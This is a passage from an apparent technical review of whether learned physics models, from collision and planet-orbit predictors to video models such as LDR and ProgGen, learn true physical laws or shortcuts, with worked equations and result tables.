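At 16:1, the rare rule wins only if its E is lower by more than τ log 16, or about 2.77τ. In this example its E is lower by 2, which is enough when τ is 0.5 but not when τ is 1. At 4:1 the required difference is about 1.39τ, and at 1:1 any lower E is enough. When τ is 0, frequency has no effect and the rule with the lowest E always wins.

The researchers can change τ without retraining, but this doesn't remove every effect of frequency, because the network that supplies b and A also learned from the unbalanced mix.

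### What the collision models predicted

RIFT had the lowest position errors of all the methods. Averaged over both objects and the five predicted seconds, its error was 0.090 metres in two dimensions and 0.099 in three. The five other methods trained on TailWorld also received the demonstrations. The best of these were MaNGO in two dimensions and NCF in three, each with an error of 0.177 metres. RIFT did not lead on every measure. For example, a method called GEPS predicted total momentum slightly better in two dimensions.

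Two pretrained video generators, Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Wan2.2, did much worse, with errors of 0.44 to 0.69. But neither was trained on TailWorld, so their errors are weak evidence about the effect of the sampling ratios.

The plotted trajectories show more clearly which rule each method followed. In rare-rule scenes, MaNGO's objects moved after the collision more as the common rule predicts, even though MaNGO had received a demonstration of the rare one. RIFT's objects stayed close to the correct paths. Xiao and colleagues also swapped the demonstration while keeping the new scene fixed. RIFT's predictions then shifted in the right direction in every valid two-dimensional test, and no other method combined such reliable shifts with as large a gain in accuracy.

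Without a demonstration, RIFT had higher errors than the methods it was compared with. A short demonstration, ending 0.6 seconds after the first collision, was enough to bring its errors below theirs. With the full six-second demonstration, its errors were low at all three sampling ratios.

### When a common rule is the better guess

Preferring the common rule is sometimes correct. Suppose that outside the laboratory, too, the common rule holds 16 times as often as the rare one, and that a blurry demonstration is four times as likely under the rare rule. The odds are still 16 to 4 in favour of the common rule, so choosing it is right four times out of five. If E measures how improbable the demonstration is on a logarithmic scale, RIFT with τ = 1 makes the same calculation. The demonstration lowers the rare rule's E, relative to the common rule's, by log 4, or about 1.39, which is less than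 the log 16, or about 2.77, needed to offset the common rule's greater frequency.

If both rules are equally common where someone uses the model, the same blurry demonstration makes the rare rule the better choice, again four times out of five. Image classification has the same problem. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary training favours the most frequent labels. They corrected for this by adjusting the model's scores according to label frequency, which can be done even after training. The correction suits tests in which every class counts equally, like those that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) considers. A sensible value of τ therefore depends on how common each rule will be in use, which the training data may not show.

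A rule's frequency in training should matter less as the evidence gets clearer. If the demonstration had been 1,000 times as likely under the rare rule, the odds would have favoured that rule by about 60 to 1. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that RIFT's results depend less on τ when it has the full demonstration. TailWorld's bias tests use scenes in which the two futures clearly differ, so a model that still follows the common rule after a full demonstration is probably using the evidence poorly.

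Models that answer questions about videos make similar errors. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, showed 13 openly available models three examples of collisions that break the laws of physics, such as an object that hits an equally heavy one and continues at full speed. Most of the models answered questions about new collisions of the same kind less accurately than questions about lawful ones. Their accuracy usually fell further when the example videos came without written questions and answers, so the text had provided much of their apparent ability to pick up a new rule.

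The preference varies widely between newer models. Zhang and colleagues altered gravity, friction, restitution or other properties in simulated videos and asked models which property had changed, with "nothing" as an option. Qwen3.8-27B wrongly chose "nothing" on 64% of the questions about altered videos, compared with 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But Luna identified the actual change only 53% of the time, so a model can avoid the familiar answer without working out the rule.

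## Planetary orbits: how a model's design selects the law it learns

In the coin and collision experiments, researchers changed a model's training examples. Researchers can also influence which rule a model learns by changing its design, and some of the clearest experiments on this use simulated planets. The models in these experiments predict a planet's next position from its earlier coordinates, given at regular intervals, rather than from video. The experiments are still relevant to video models because the planets obey a known law, more than one rule fits their paths, and researchers can vary the design one choice at a time.

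### Accurate orbits and erratic forces

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r, where G is a constant:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million solar systems simulated with this law, each with a star and up to ten planets. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

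The model could be this accurate either by calculating forces or by continuing curves. To find out which, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet. They first tested it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 systems with one star and one planet, and tested it on 1,000 more. The training data included two points from each test system, so the model had some information about the masses and mainly had to learn the effect of distance. Finally, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of 1,000 predictions. They call each sample a galaxy.

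| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. Three of them don't contain the distance, so they would make the force on a planet the same all the way round its orbit. The search itself is not at fault. Vafa and colleagues also ran it on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar labelled cases, and it found Newton's law in all five samples.

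They conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and the same pool of test cases, and if the model's predictions are erratic, a search for a short formula can easily return a different one each time. The table is good evidence that the model's forces follow no simple law, but weaker evidence that the model uses several different laws.

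### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers only one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise according to the physical state, which here consists of six numbers: the planet's position and velocity relative to the star (two numbers each) and the two masses.

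The researchers first choose a random weighted sum of the six numbers and calculate it for 100 points taken from different orbits. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these 100 examples. They repeat this with new sums and new orbits until they have 100 copies, each trained to output something different. All the copies then make predictions for the same new orbits. For any two inputs x and x′, the researchers calculate

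I(x, x′) = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²

where m(x) is a copy's prediction and the average runs over all the copies. A value near 0 means that the copies treat the two inputs alike.

If inputs x and x′ have almost the same state, every weighted sum gives them almost the same value. A copy that generalises by state should therefore give them similar outputs, whichever sum it learned. For example, one copy might output 0.50 and 0.52, and another 1.30 and 1.29. A copy that outputs 0.5 and 1.5 is distinguishing the inputs by something other than their state.

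For comparison, the researchers fit an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. They took 2,000 inputs, sorted pairs of them into 20 groups by how far apart the oracle's predictions were, and checked whether the transformer's predictions were about equally far apart. The transformer instead often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. Training a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses gave nearly the same result.

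An experiment with the board game Othello suggests a reason. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on Othello moves to reconstruct the board. The model often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Its original training had required only enough information about the board to predict moves. Predicting a planet's next position may likewise require less than the full Newtonian state.

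In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning the network destroyed the knowledge the test was meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear formula to its internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear formula applied to the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning on forces, the model's own output had a correlation of only 0.05. Fine-tuning also weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance, but not of mass.

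They attribute part of the damage to fine-tuning data in which every star had the mass of our Sun. That may explain the inaccurate force predictions in the solar system test, but the search for force laws used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The two methods also measure different things. The linear formula, which was off by about a quarter on average, shows that the network contains approximate information about force. The probe tests whether the network relies on the physical state when it learns a new task, so a model could easily pass the first test and fail this one.

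### Three missing assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the model's design. They identified three missing inductive biases.

One is spatial smoothness, meaning that nearby positions should have similar representations in the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, as if it were a word. Earth's orbit crosses about 140 of these intervals on each axis. The network represents each token by 768 numbers, which start out random, so at first interval 3,500 is no more similar to interval 3,501 than to interval 6,000. The network has to learn from data which intervals are neighbours.

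Liu and colleagues checked how well it had done so by fitting a linear formula that recovers the position from a token's 768 numbers. The formula's R² was about 0.86. When they passed a circular orbit through it, it produced four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

To see what affects this map, they trained small models on simple sine waves and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

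where D is the number of positions in the training data and V is the number of intervals. With 10,000 positions and 1,024 intervals, the formula gives an error of about 0.13. Cutting the intervals to 128 reduces this to about 0.008. The intervals are eight times fewer, and 8^1.33 is about 16, so the error shrinks 16-fold. Achieving the same improvement with more data would take about 11 times as many positions.

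The formula does not hold for the planet model. With 7,000 intervals and 20 billion training tokens, it gives an error of about one in ten million, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that extra data helps much less at larger scales. They also call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning physics, which seems too strong. The map describes the tokens before any layer has processed them, and the model probably could not predict orbits so accurately unless later layers recovered positions more precisely.

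Reducing the number of intervals makes positions coarser, so a more natural solution is to supply the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to instability. When a model generates a long path, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Tokens limit this by forcing every prediction into one of a fixed set of positions.

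To fix this, they added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the target exact, so that the model learned to recover from small errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, for orbits with semi-major axes (half the long axis of the ellipse) of 0.5 to 2. With well-chosen noise, models using ordinary numbers beat the best token models at every training set size. Without noise, the token models could do better when there was a lot of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had seen.

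The remaining bias is temporal locality, the assumption that the next position depends only on the recent past. Liu and colleagues compared a model limited to two positions with one that had a context of 100 positions and could use the whole path so far. They looked for quantities that a linear formula could recover from each network's internal activity.

| Context | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
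|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. As context length increased from 2 to 100, the models shifted steadily from Newtonian to Keplerian.

### Two routes to the same orbit

A force-based model can calculate each new position from the last two. If p is the planet's position, M the star's mass and Δt the time between positions, then

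p(t + Δt) ≈ 2p(t) − p(t − Δt) − (GM/r³) p(t) Δt²

The first two terms are the same constant-velocity estimate that RIFT uses, and the last adds the star's pull. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. Suppose a planet circling a star at (0, 0) with radius 1 has moved from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). At constant velocity, it would next move to (1.0199, 0.1987). The star's pull reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, so the planet moves to (0.9799, 0.1987) instead.

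A curve-fitting model can ignore forces. The earlier positions all lie on a circle of radius 1, spaced 0.2 radians apart, so the next one should be another 0.2 radians along, at (0.9801, 0.1987). The two answers differ by about 0.0001. (On an ellipse, the model also has to learn that planets move faster when they are closer to the star.)

The answers agree because an inverse-square force makes every planet bound to a single star move in an ellipse. Fitting ellipses is a much better rule than linking red with slow motion because it also works for new planets and new stars, but it fails when the path is no longer a single ellipse.

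If a collision suddenly raised the speed of the planet on the circle from 1 to 1.2, the planet would move onto a new ellipse that reaches a distance of 2.57. This ellipse is within the range of shapes and sizes in the training data, and a force-based model could follow it from two positions after the collision. A model that fitted one ellipse to 98 positions from before the collision and two from after it would keep the planet too close to the old circle.

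Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to do better on unfamiliar motion, but they report no test of this. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the paper, Liu adds that the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion, so training on more varied systems should favour Newton's solution.

On ordinary orbits, the longer contexts gave lower prediction errors. A forecast from only two positions is sensitive to small errors in them. If each position is off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the estimated velocity is off by 0.1, a tenth of the planet's speed on the circular orbit. Fitting a curve to many positions averages out such errors. An in-distribution test would therefore favour the ellipse model, even if researchers wanted a model that had learned the force law.

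### How much of Newton's answer a short context supplies

In the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as general and requiring little knowledge of the law. That is fair for smoothness and stability, but harder to accept for a context of exactly two positions. They chose two because Newton's law determines acceleration, so the two most recent positions are enough to predict the next. Researchers who did not know the law and chose the context length by accuracy would end up with a long context and the ellipse model.

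The choice also depends on a simplification in the data. Every star in these simulations has the same pull, so two positions determine the rest of the orbit. The stars in the original experiment had different masses, which the model had to infer from the planet's path. Two positions show how fast the planet is moving, but measuring how strongly its path bends takes at least three, so a two-position model could not have solved the original task.

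The short context favours the force-based solution, but the model must still learn that the force points towards the star and weakens with the square of the distance. The short context also does not rule out ellipses, because two positions are enough to determine the ellipse when the star's pull is known. A linear formula could still recover the ellipse's shape fairly well from the short-context model.

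A weaker form of the same assumption can work without shortening the context. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) uses grids of black and white cells. In each of these worlds, a fixed rule sets a cell's next colour from its present colour and the number of black cells around it. Guo and Liu reserved half of the 262,144 possible rules for testing. A model was given eight frames of a world with a reserved rule and had to generate the next eight without any wrong cells.

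A small transformer managed this in 25.8% of tests. Guo and Liu then included each cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame in that cell's input, so that every situation was paired with its outcome, and success rose to 99.9%. The model still received all eight frames and had to work out the rule, so this design reveals less of the answer than a two-position context does. However, it assumes that rules act between neighbours and over one step.

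In *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, Yang (2026) tried to get a planet model to learn forces rather than ellipses while keeping its context at 100 positions. Yang gave the model an additional input from a second network, which was designed to represent interactions between pairs of bodies. The score for force minus the score for ellipse shape rose from −0.273 to −0.115, closing more than half of the gap, but ellipse shape was still easier to recover than force.

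### Reading a force and using it

The label "Newtonian" is based on a linear formula that recovers the force from the network's activity. Vafa and colleagues point out that when such formulas can recover several quantities, they cannot show which one the model uses. Both models that Liu and colleagues compared contain a good deal of information about forces and ellipses.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that a network can encode a physical quantity and still barely use it, depending on what it is trained to predict. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's motion, and a linear formula recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded energy with the value from a different state. The energy of the predicted next state hardly changed in response, and its correlation with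 the substituted energy was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same internal activity to predict how high the pendulum would swing, the same replacement changed the prediction almost exactly as expected, with a correlation of 0.97.

Force is a particularly awkward case. Rearranging the equation for the next position gives the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass:

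acceleration ≈ [p(t + Δt) − 2p(t) + p(t − Δt)] / Δt²

This is a weighted sum of the predicted position and the two before it. A linear formula could therefore recover the force from any network that holds these three positions, even one that predicts the next position by continuing an ellipse. Liao and Cao put quantities linked this directly to the output in a separate, confounded category. This does not explain how Liu and colleagues could also recover the *strength* of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. They did not test whether editing the force inside the network would bend the planet's path to match.

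*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) applies stricter standards to transformers that predict a simpler motion, that of a mass on a spring. Its criteria for whether a model uses a method include causal tests as well as whether a formula can recover the method's intermediate quantities. By these criteria, the transformers used the matrix exponential, a known numerical method that multiplies position and velocity by a matrix to advance them together.

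In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the position tokens and a long context but trained a planet model to output angular momentum as well, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, even though the model did not use the extra output to generate them. Across their experiments, however, a more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

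## A video model that computes velocity and acceleration

The planet models received coordinates, so their designers could build in assumptions about motion without dealing with images. A video model must first extract coordinates from the images. Li and colleagues' model, Latent Dynamics Reasoning (LDR), reduces each frame to a short list of positions and sizes, calculates velocities and accelerations from the differences between frames, and uses a neural network only to predict how the accelerations change. LDR handled unfamiliar balls far better than a diffusion model did. However, the arithmetic built into LDR already contains all the physics required for several of the tasks, so its success on those tasks is weak evidence that it learned a law of motion.

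### From three frames to the fourth

An encoder turns a frame into a set of maps, each showing where some visual feature is strong. LDR keeps only the centre and the spread of each map. If a feature has 20% of its strength in column 5, 60% in column 6 and 20% in column 7, its centre is column 6 and its spread is about 0.6 columns. The centre shifts right when the ball moves right, and the spread increases when the ball grows. The whole model is trained together to reproduce the video, so the encoder learns which features to use without being given the ball's position.

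Let s be one of these numbers, such as the horizontal centre. The model receives three conditioning frames, so it starts with s₀, s₁ and s₂. With one frame as the unit of time, velocity and acceleration are just differences:

v₁ = s₁ − s₀ and v₂ = s₂ − s₁

a₂ = v₂ − v₁

To predict the next frame, the model adds these back up in reverse order:

a₃ = a₂ + f

v₃ = v₂ + a₃

s₃ = s₂ + v₃

The correction f is the only learned part of these steps. A small network calculates it from the position and velocity three frames before the new one (here s₀ and v₁). The model then repeats the three steps until it has predicted 29 frames.

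The table shows three predictions for two balls, with f = 0. One ball moves at a constant 1.5 units per second. The other starts at rest and falls under gravity of 10 units per second squared. Frames are a tenth of a second apart, and the model receives frames 0 to 2.

| Frame | Constant speed: velocity | Constant speed: position | Falling: velocity | Falling: distance fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
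| 0 | – | 2.00 | – | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 (predicted) | 0.15 | 2.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 (predicted) | 0.15 | 2.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 5 (predicted) | 0.15 | 2.75 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

The first ball's acceleration is 0, so its velocity stays the same. The second ball's is 0.10, so its velocity grows by that much in every frame. Both predictions are exact. After half a second, for instance, the true distance fallen is ½ × 10 × 0.5², or 1.25. With f at zero, the three steps reduce to one fixed formula:

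s₃ = 3s₂ − 3s₁ + s₀

This is correct for any motion with constant acceleration, at any speed. (RIFT's starting estimate assumed constant velocity, so LDR goes one step further.)

To draw the new frame, LDR compares the predicted coordinates with those of the third opening frame, works out how each part of that frame should move, and shifts its pixels accordingly. It has no noise to remove, so it needs only one pass. On the same processor, it produced a clip in 0.036 seconds, while the diffusion baseline took 5.2 seconds.

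### Results on five tasks

Li and colleagues used the three tasks from the original ball experiments (uniform motion, parabolas and collisions) and added two more. In the bouncing task, a thrown ball bounces off the ground and loses energy each time. In the looming task, a ball grows or shrinks at a steady rate as it moves. Each task has 30,000 training clips. Training speeds run from 1 to 4, and OOD speeds go as low as 0.05 and as high as 6. The error is the distance between the ball's position in the generated video and its true position, in a world ten units wide.

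They also trained two altered versions of LDR. One keeps the coordinates but has a network predict the change in them without calculating acceleration. The other keeps the arithmetic but applies it to the diffusion model's compressed latent instead of to coordinates.

| Model | ID error | OOD error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion baseline | 0.069 | 0.369 | 0.300 |
| LDR without the motion arithmetic | 0.104 | 0.273 | 0.168 |
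| LDR without coordinates | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.090 |
| LDR | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.013 |

(These are averages over the five tasks, with a separate model for each task and frames of 256 by 256 pixels. Rounding accounts for small differences between the gaps and the errors.)

The coordinates and the arithmetic both matter, but the arithmetic matters more. The version with coordinates but no arithmetic did worse than the diffusion model on bouncing balls, with a gap of 0.346 against 0.179, and on collisions, with a gap of 0.201 against 0.134.

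The arithmetic needs coordinates because constant velocity is simple only when motion is described by position. If a ball reaches a pixel in the last of the three opening frames, the pixel's brightness goes 0, 0, 1. Its "velocity" is then 0 followed by 1, its "acceleration" is 1, and the formula predicts a brightness of 3 in the next frame. The numbers in a compressed latent are more complicated than brightness, but they also describe what is at a fixed place in the picture, so the learned correction has to make much larger changes. The version that uses latents also had to use the compressor's decoder, so it lost the pixel shifting as well as the coordinates, and the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the coordinates.

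The arithmetic helped even more when Li and colleagues trained one model on all five tasks together. The version without it failed on familiar balls, with an average ID error of 0.494. It confused the tasks, for example by pulling balls downward when they should have moved horizontally. The full LDR had errors of 0.050 ID and 0.068 OOD. It depends less on identifying the task, because the opening frames show whether a ball is accelerating.

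The paper's main claim is that LDR's gap is more than 20 times smaller than the baseline's. This holds at the higher resolution, for both separate and joint training. At 128 by 128 pixels, the ratio is 19.6 with separate models and only 5.1 with joint training, where the baseline's gap was 0.127 and LDR's was 0.025. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it's hard to know how much the ratio would vary between runs.

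The baseline is also the smallest diffusion model in the original study, and Li and colleagues trained it for 10,000 to 20,000 steps instead of 100,000. Its size probably matters little, since Kang and colleagues found in the ball study that larger networks did no better on unfamiliar balls in uniform motion. The shorter training may matter more, but the baseline had learned the familiar cases reasonably well, with an average error only 0.025 higher than LDR's. In uniform motion, its weakest task, its error was nearly nine times as large on unfamiliar balls as on familiar ones.

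### How much LDR had to learn

The arithmetic alone can solve three of the five tasks, because the correct value of f in them is always zero. Balls in uniform motion have zero acceleration, balls following parabolas have constant acceleration, and the radius of a looming ball changes at a constant rate. Good results on these tasks therefore don't show that the model learned a law from the videos.

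| Task | What f has to supply | LDR's OOD error | LDR's gap | Baseline's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform motion | Nothing | 0.046 | 0.003 | 0.624 |
| Looming | Nothing | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.179 |
| Parabola | Nothing | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.383 |
| Bouncing | A sudden change at each bounce | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.179 |
| Collision | A sudden change for both balls | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.134 |

LDR's gaps are largest for bouncing and collisions, the two tasks that need learning, which together account for about 70% of its average gap. Its advantage over the baseline is also smaller on these tasks. The baseline's gap is about 200 times LDR's for uniform motion, but only 10 times for bouncing and 5 times for collisions.

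Collisions are hard for this design because f has to produce two precise corrections in a row. In an earlier example, a small ball moving right at 3 units per second hit a larger one and moved left at 3.4. Its velocity per frame changes from 0.30 to −0.34. If the impact falls exactly on a frame, the acceleration has to be −0.64 for one frame and then return to zero, so f must be −0.64 and then +0.64. If the second value were 0.63, an acceleration of −0.01 would remain for the rest of the clip, and twenty frames later the ball would be 2.1 units out of place. The network also has to predict the impact, since its inputs are three frames old.

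LDR's results on collisions are fairly good. In the frames after impact, its error rose from 0.063 on familiar balls to 0.104 on unfamiliar ones, while the baseline's rose from 0.070 to 0.333. The learned correction must therefore work to some extent outside the training range. But part of the advantage comes from the arithmetic, because a model that moves the balls correctly before the impact also gets the time and place of the impact right. Comparing velocities just after impact, in clips where both models had the approach right, would separate the effect of the correction from that of the arithmetic.

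The encoder also contributes to LDR's accuracy. An error of 0.001 in the measured acceleration would put a ball 0.435 units out of place by the last predicted frame. LDR's average error on unfamiliar balls in uniform motion was 0.046, or little more than a pixel. Either the encoder locates the ball to a small fraction of a pixel, or the network has learned to correct the drift. Running LDR with f fixed at zero would show which is true, but Li and colleagues do not report this test.

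The encoder's task is also easier than it looks, because it processes one frame at a time and a new speed does not make any single frame unusual. A ball at position 5 looks the same whether it is moving at 1 or at 6. Only the new ball sizes produce frames unlike those the encoder was trained on. The diffusion model processes the whole clip together, so a new speed produces a combination of frames that was not in its training data.

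#### A blue square moving left

In one test, Li and colleagues trained LDR only on red balls moving from left to right, then showed it a blue square moving from right to left. LDR continued the motion correctly and kept the square's color and shape, while the diffusion model failed. LDR also succeeded with a ball painted with the Earth's surface and with a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu. These results are example clips without error figures, so they don't show how often LDR succeeds.

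LDR's design explains most of why this result looks like the opposite of the earlier tests, in which a diffusion model turned blue balls into squares. The blue pixels come from the opening frame, which LDR only shifts, so the model has little opportunity to replace them with red ones. It gets the direction by subtracting successive positions. If the square's position goes from 8.00 to 7.85 to 7.70, its velocity is −0.15, and adding this again gives the next position, 7.55. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's velocities and accelerations are "measured rather than learned".

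The encoder still had to track a shape and colour it had never seen, and the learned correction had to generalise to a leftward velocity by staying near zero. The design doesn't guarantee either, so both would be worth measuring.

The features that protect appearance in LDR may also prevent it from modelling changes in appearance, such as an object gradually changing colour. Li and colleagues also suspect that a list of centres and spreads is too simple for richer scenes.

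#### Whether the physics was supplied

One objection to LDR is that it obeys the law of inertia only because its designers built that law in. This is largely right for uniform motion but less so for falling balls, because the designers did not build in the strength of gravity, or even its existence. LDR measures the acceleration in the opening frames, and its design assumes that this acceleration will continue. This assumption is much more general than the law of any one task, and it resembles the smoothness and short-context assumptions in the planet experiments. But the planet model with a short context still had to learn how force depends on distance, whereas LDR has no such law left to learn for steady motion.

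Supplying a reliable assumption is sensible engineering if the goal is correct videos, but it matters for the claim that LDR learned the dynamics from pixels. Only tasks where acceleration changes could support that claim. A planet's orbit would be a good addition, because the direction and strength of the pull change continuously and the network would have to learn how they change.

### What theory predicts about extrapolation

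Li and colleagues justify their design with a theoretical result about what networks do outside their training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They proved that if we move away from the origin in any fixed direction, the output of a two-layer network of this type approaches a straight line. In symbols, for a direction v and a distance t,

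output at (t + h)v − output at tv → β·h as t grows

where β is a slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an extremely wide network trained in very small steps, but in experiments with ordinary networks the outputs also became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

A network trained on y = x² for inputs between −2 and 2 will therefore become inaccurate soon after x = 2. If it continued in a straight line with the curve's slope at x = 2, which is 4, it would give 12 at x = 4 instead of 16.

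Xu and colleagues' second theorem gives a case where extrapolation works. If the true rule is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, the network converges to the rule everywhere as the amount of data grows. In experiments, errors became much larger when the training inputs had one value fixed or were limited to one sign. Xu and colleagues suggest that missing directions are one reason accidental correlations cause trouble. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack some combinations of features, and the condition fails. Training on balls that only move right also leaves out directions, so this theorem does not guarantee LDR's success with the leftward square.

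LDR's paper summarises this work in three ways, and the original supports only part of them:

- Outside its training data, a network follows the bias of its architecture "rather than the data it has seen". Architecture does matter, but the second theorem shows that the range of directions in the data matters too.
- A plain network "flattens toward the training mean". Xu and colleagues proved that the output becomes straight, and a straight line can keep rising or falling.
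- A plain network reverts to the closest training sample. Li and colleagues also cite the ball study for this, and the idea comes from there. Xu and colleagues did not show it.

The second and third descriptions also conflict, since one predicts the average training speed for a slow ball and the other predicts the nearest training speed.

The second description better fits the study of image and text models mentioned at the start, in which Kang and colleagues found that outputs often drift towards the best constant answer. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. Xu and colleagues consider inputs that grow ever larger along one direction, whereas Kang and colleagues used changes such as rotating pictures or adding noise. Turning a digit on its side does not make its pixel values larger. A slow ball is more like the rotated digit, so we can't predict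 what a video model will do with it directly from the straight-line theorem.

A different part of the original paper does offer good support for LDR. Xu and colleagues propose that a network extrapolates well if its designers build in the difficult, non-linear steps and leave only linear ones for it to learn. They tested this on objects moving under gravity, using a network that calculates interactions between pairs of objects. With masses, positions and velocities as input, the network did poorly at unfamiliar masses and distances. They then supplied the non-linear gravity term for each pair as an extra input. The network's predictions at unfamiliar values improved a lot, even though it could have calculated this term from the inputs it already had.

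LDR uses the same strategy. The relation between pixels and motion is non-linear, but once the encoder has found the coordinates, the formula 3s₂ − 3s₁ + s₀ is linear in them. An ordinary network given the coordinates might therefore learn the formula from varied enough data, without having it built in. Collisions between two balls remain non-linear, which fits with LDR having its largest gap there.

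### A program instead of a network

The program for the ball videos came from ProgGen, a system by Tang and colleagues. ProgGen appeared in 2025, the year before LDR, and was supplied with even more of the physics. For each type of scene, a language model writes three programs: one finds the objects with existing detection and tracking software, one runs the simulator, and one draws the result. The programs contain blanks for unknown numbers, such as the strength of gravity, and an optimiser fills these in from a few training videos.

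This leaves so little to fit that a handful of clips is enough. The table gives velocity errors by number of training videos.

| Training videos | Uniform motion, ID | Uniform motion, OOD | Collision, ID | Collision, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0192 | 0.0185 | 0.4805 | 0.2879 |
| 10 | 0.0187 | 0.0176 | 0.0385 | 0.0418 |
| 100 | 0.0175 | 0.0164 | 0.0340 | 0.0321 |

For uniform motion, one video does almost as well as a hundred, and unfamiliar speeds cause no extra error. For comparison, Kang and colleagues' diffusion model with 310 million parameters had an OOD error of 0.427 after training on 3 million videos. The comparison is approximate, because ProgGen's tests used clips of 20 frames instead of 32. Collisions again need more learning. With one video the errors are very large, presumably because a single impact does not pin down the missing numbers. (Elsewhere in the paper, Tang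 and colleagues give lower errors for ten videos, including 0.0241 for unfamiliar collisions, and do not explain the difference.)

Li and colleagues describe LDR as the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics beyond its training data. They do not discuss ProgGen, which had already extrapolated on two of the same tasks. Tang and colleagues also tested Galileo, a 2015 system that combines a physics engine with estimates of objects' properties. Galileo's error on uniform motion was 0.0176 in distribution and 0.0187 out of distribution. LDR could still be first if "learned" excludes systems with a ready-made physics engine, but by that standard LDR's results on uniform motion hardly count either.

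LDR has the advantage of not needing a description of the scene or software trained to recognise objects, both of which ProgGen depends on. In a second test, with a pole balanced on a moving cart, ProgGen's prompt named the system as the classic CartPole environment and listed the four quantities that describe its state. The detection software sometimes labelled the pole as "the black cart", and a second model used to check the labels also made mistakes.

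ProgGen's knowledge of motion comes mainly from the language model's training text, so its low errors are not evidence that a model can learn these laws from video. The same knowledge could make its predictions worse in a simulation with altered laws. Most of the models that Sreekumar and Boddeti tested did worse on collisions that break the laws of physics, even when given examples. LDR has no such prior knowledge of collisions, so it would have to learn an altered law the same way as a real one.

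## Pretrained video models fine-tuned on simulated falls and swings

LDR handled unfamiliar speeds because its designers built in an assumption about motion. Pretraining might also supply such assumptions. Real video shows cups falling and lamps swinging in many colours and sizes, so a model pretrained on a huge amount of it might already be biased towards the intended rule when a few thousand simulated clips fit several. This isn't guaranteed, since the pretrained Wan model still learned to predict a spring's speed from its colour. In experiments with falling objects and shaken lamps, pretrained models learned realistic motion from a few thousand clips and sometimes extended it beyond the training range, but they often inferred the starting scene incorrectly.

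### One future for two different frames

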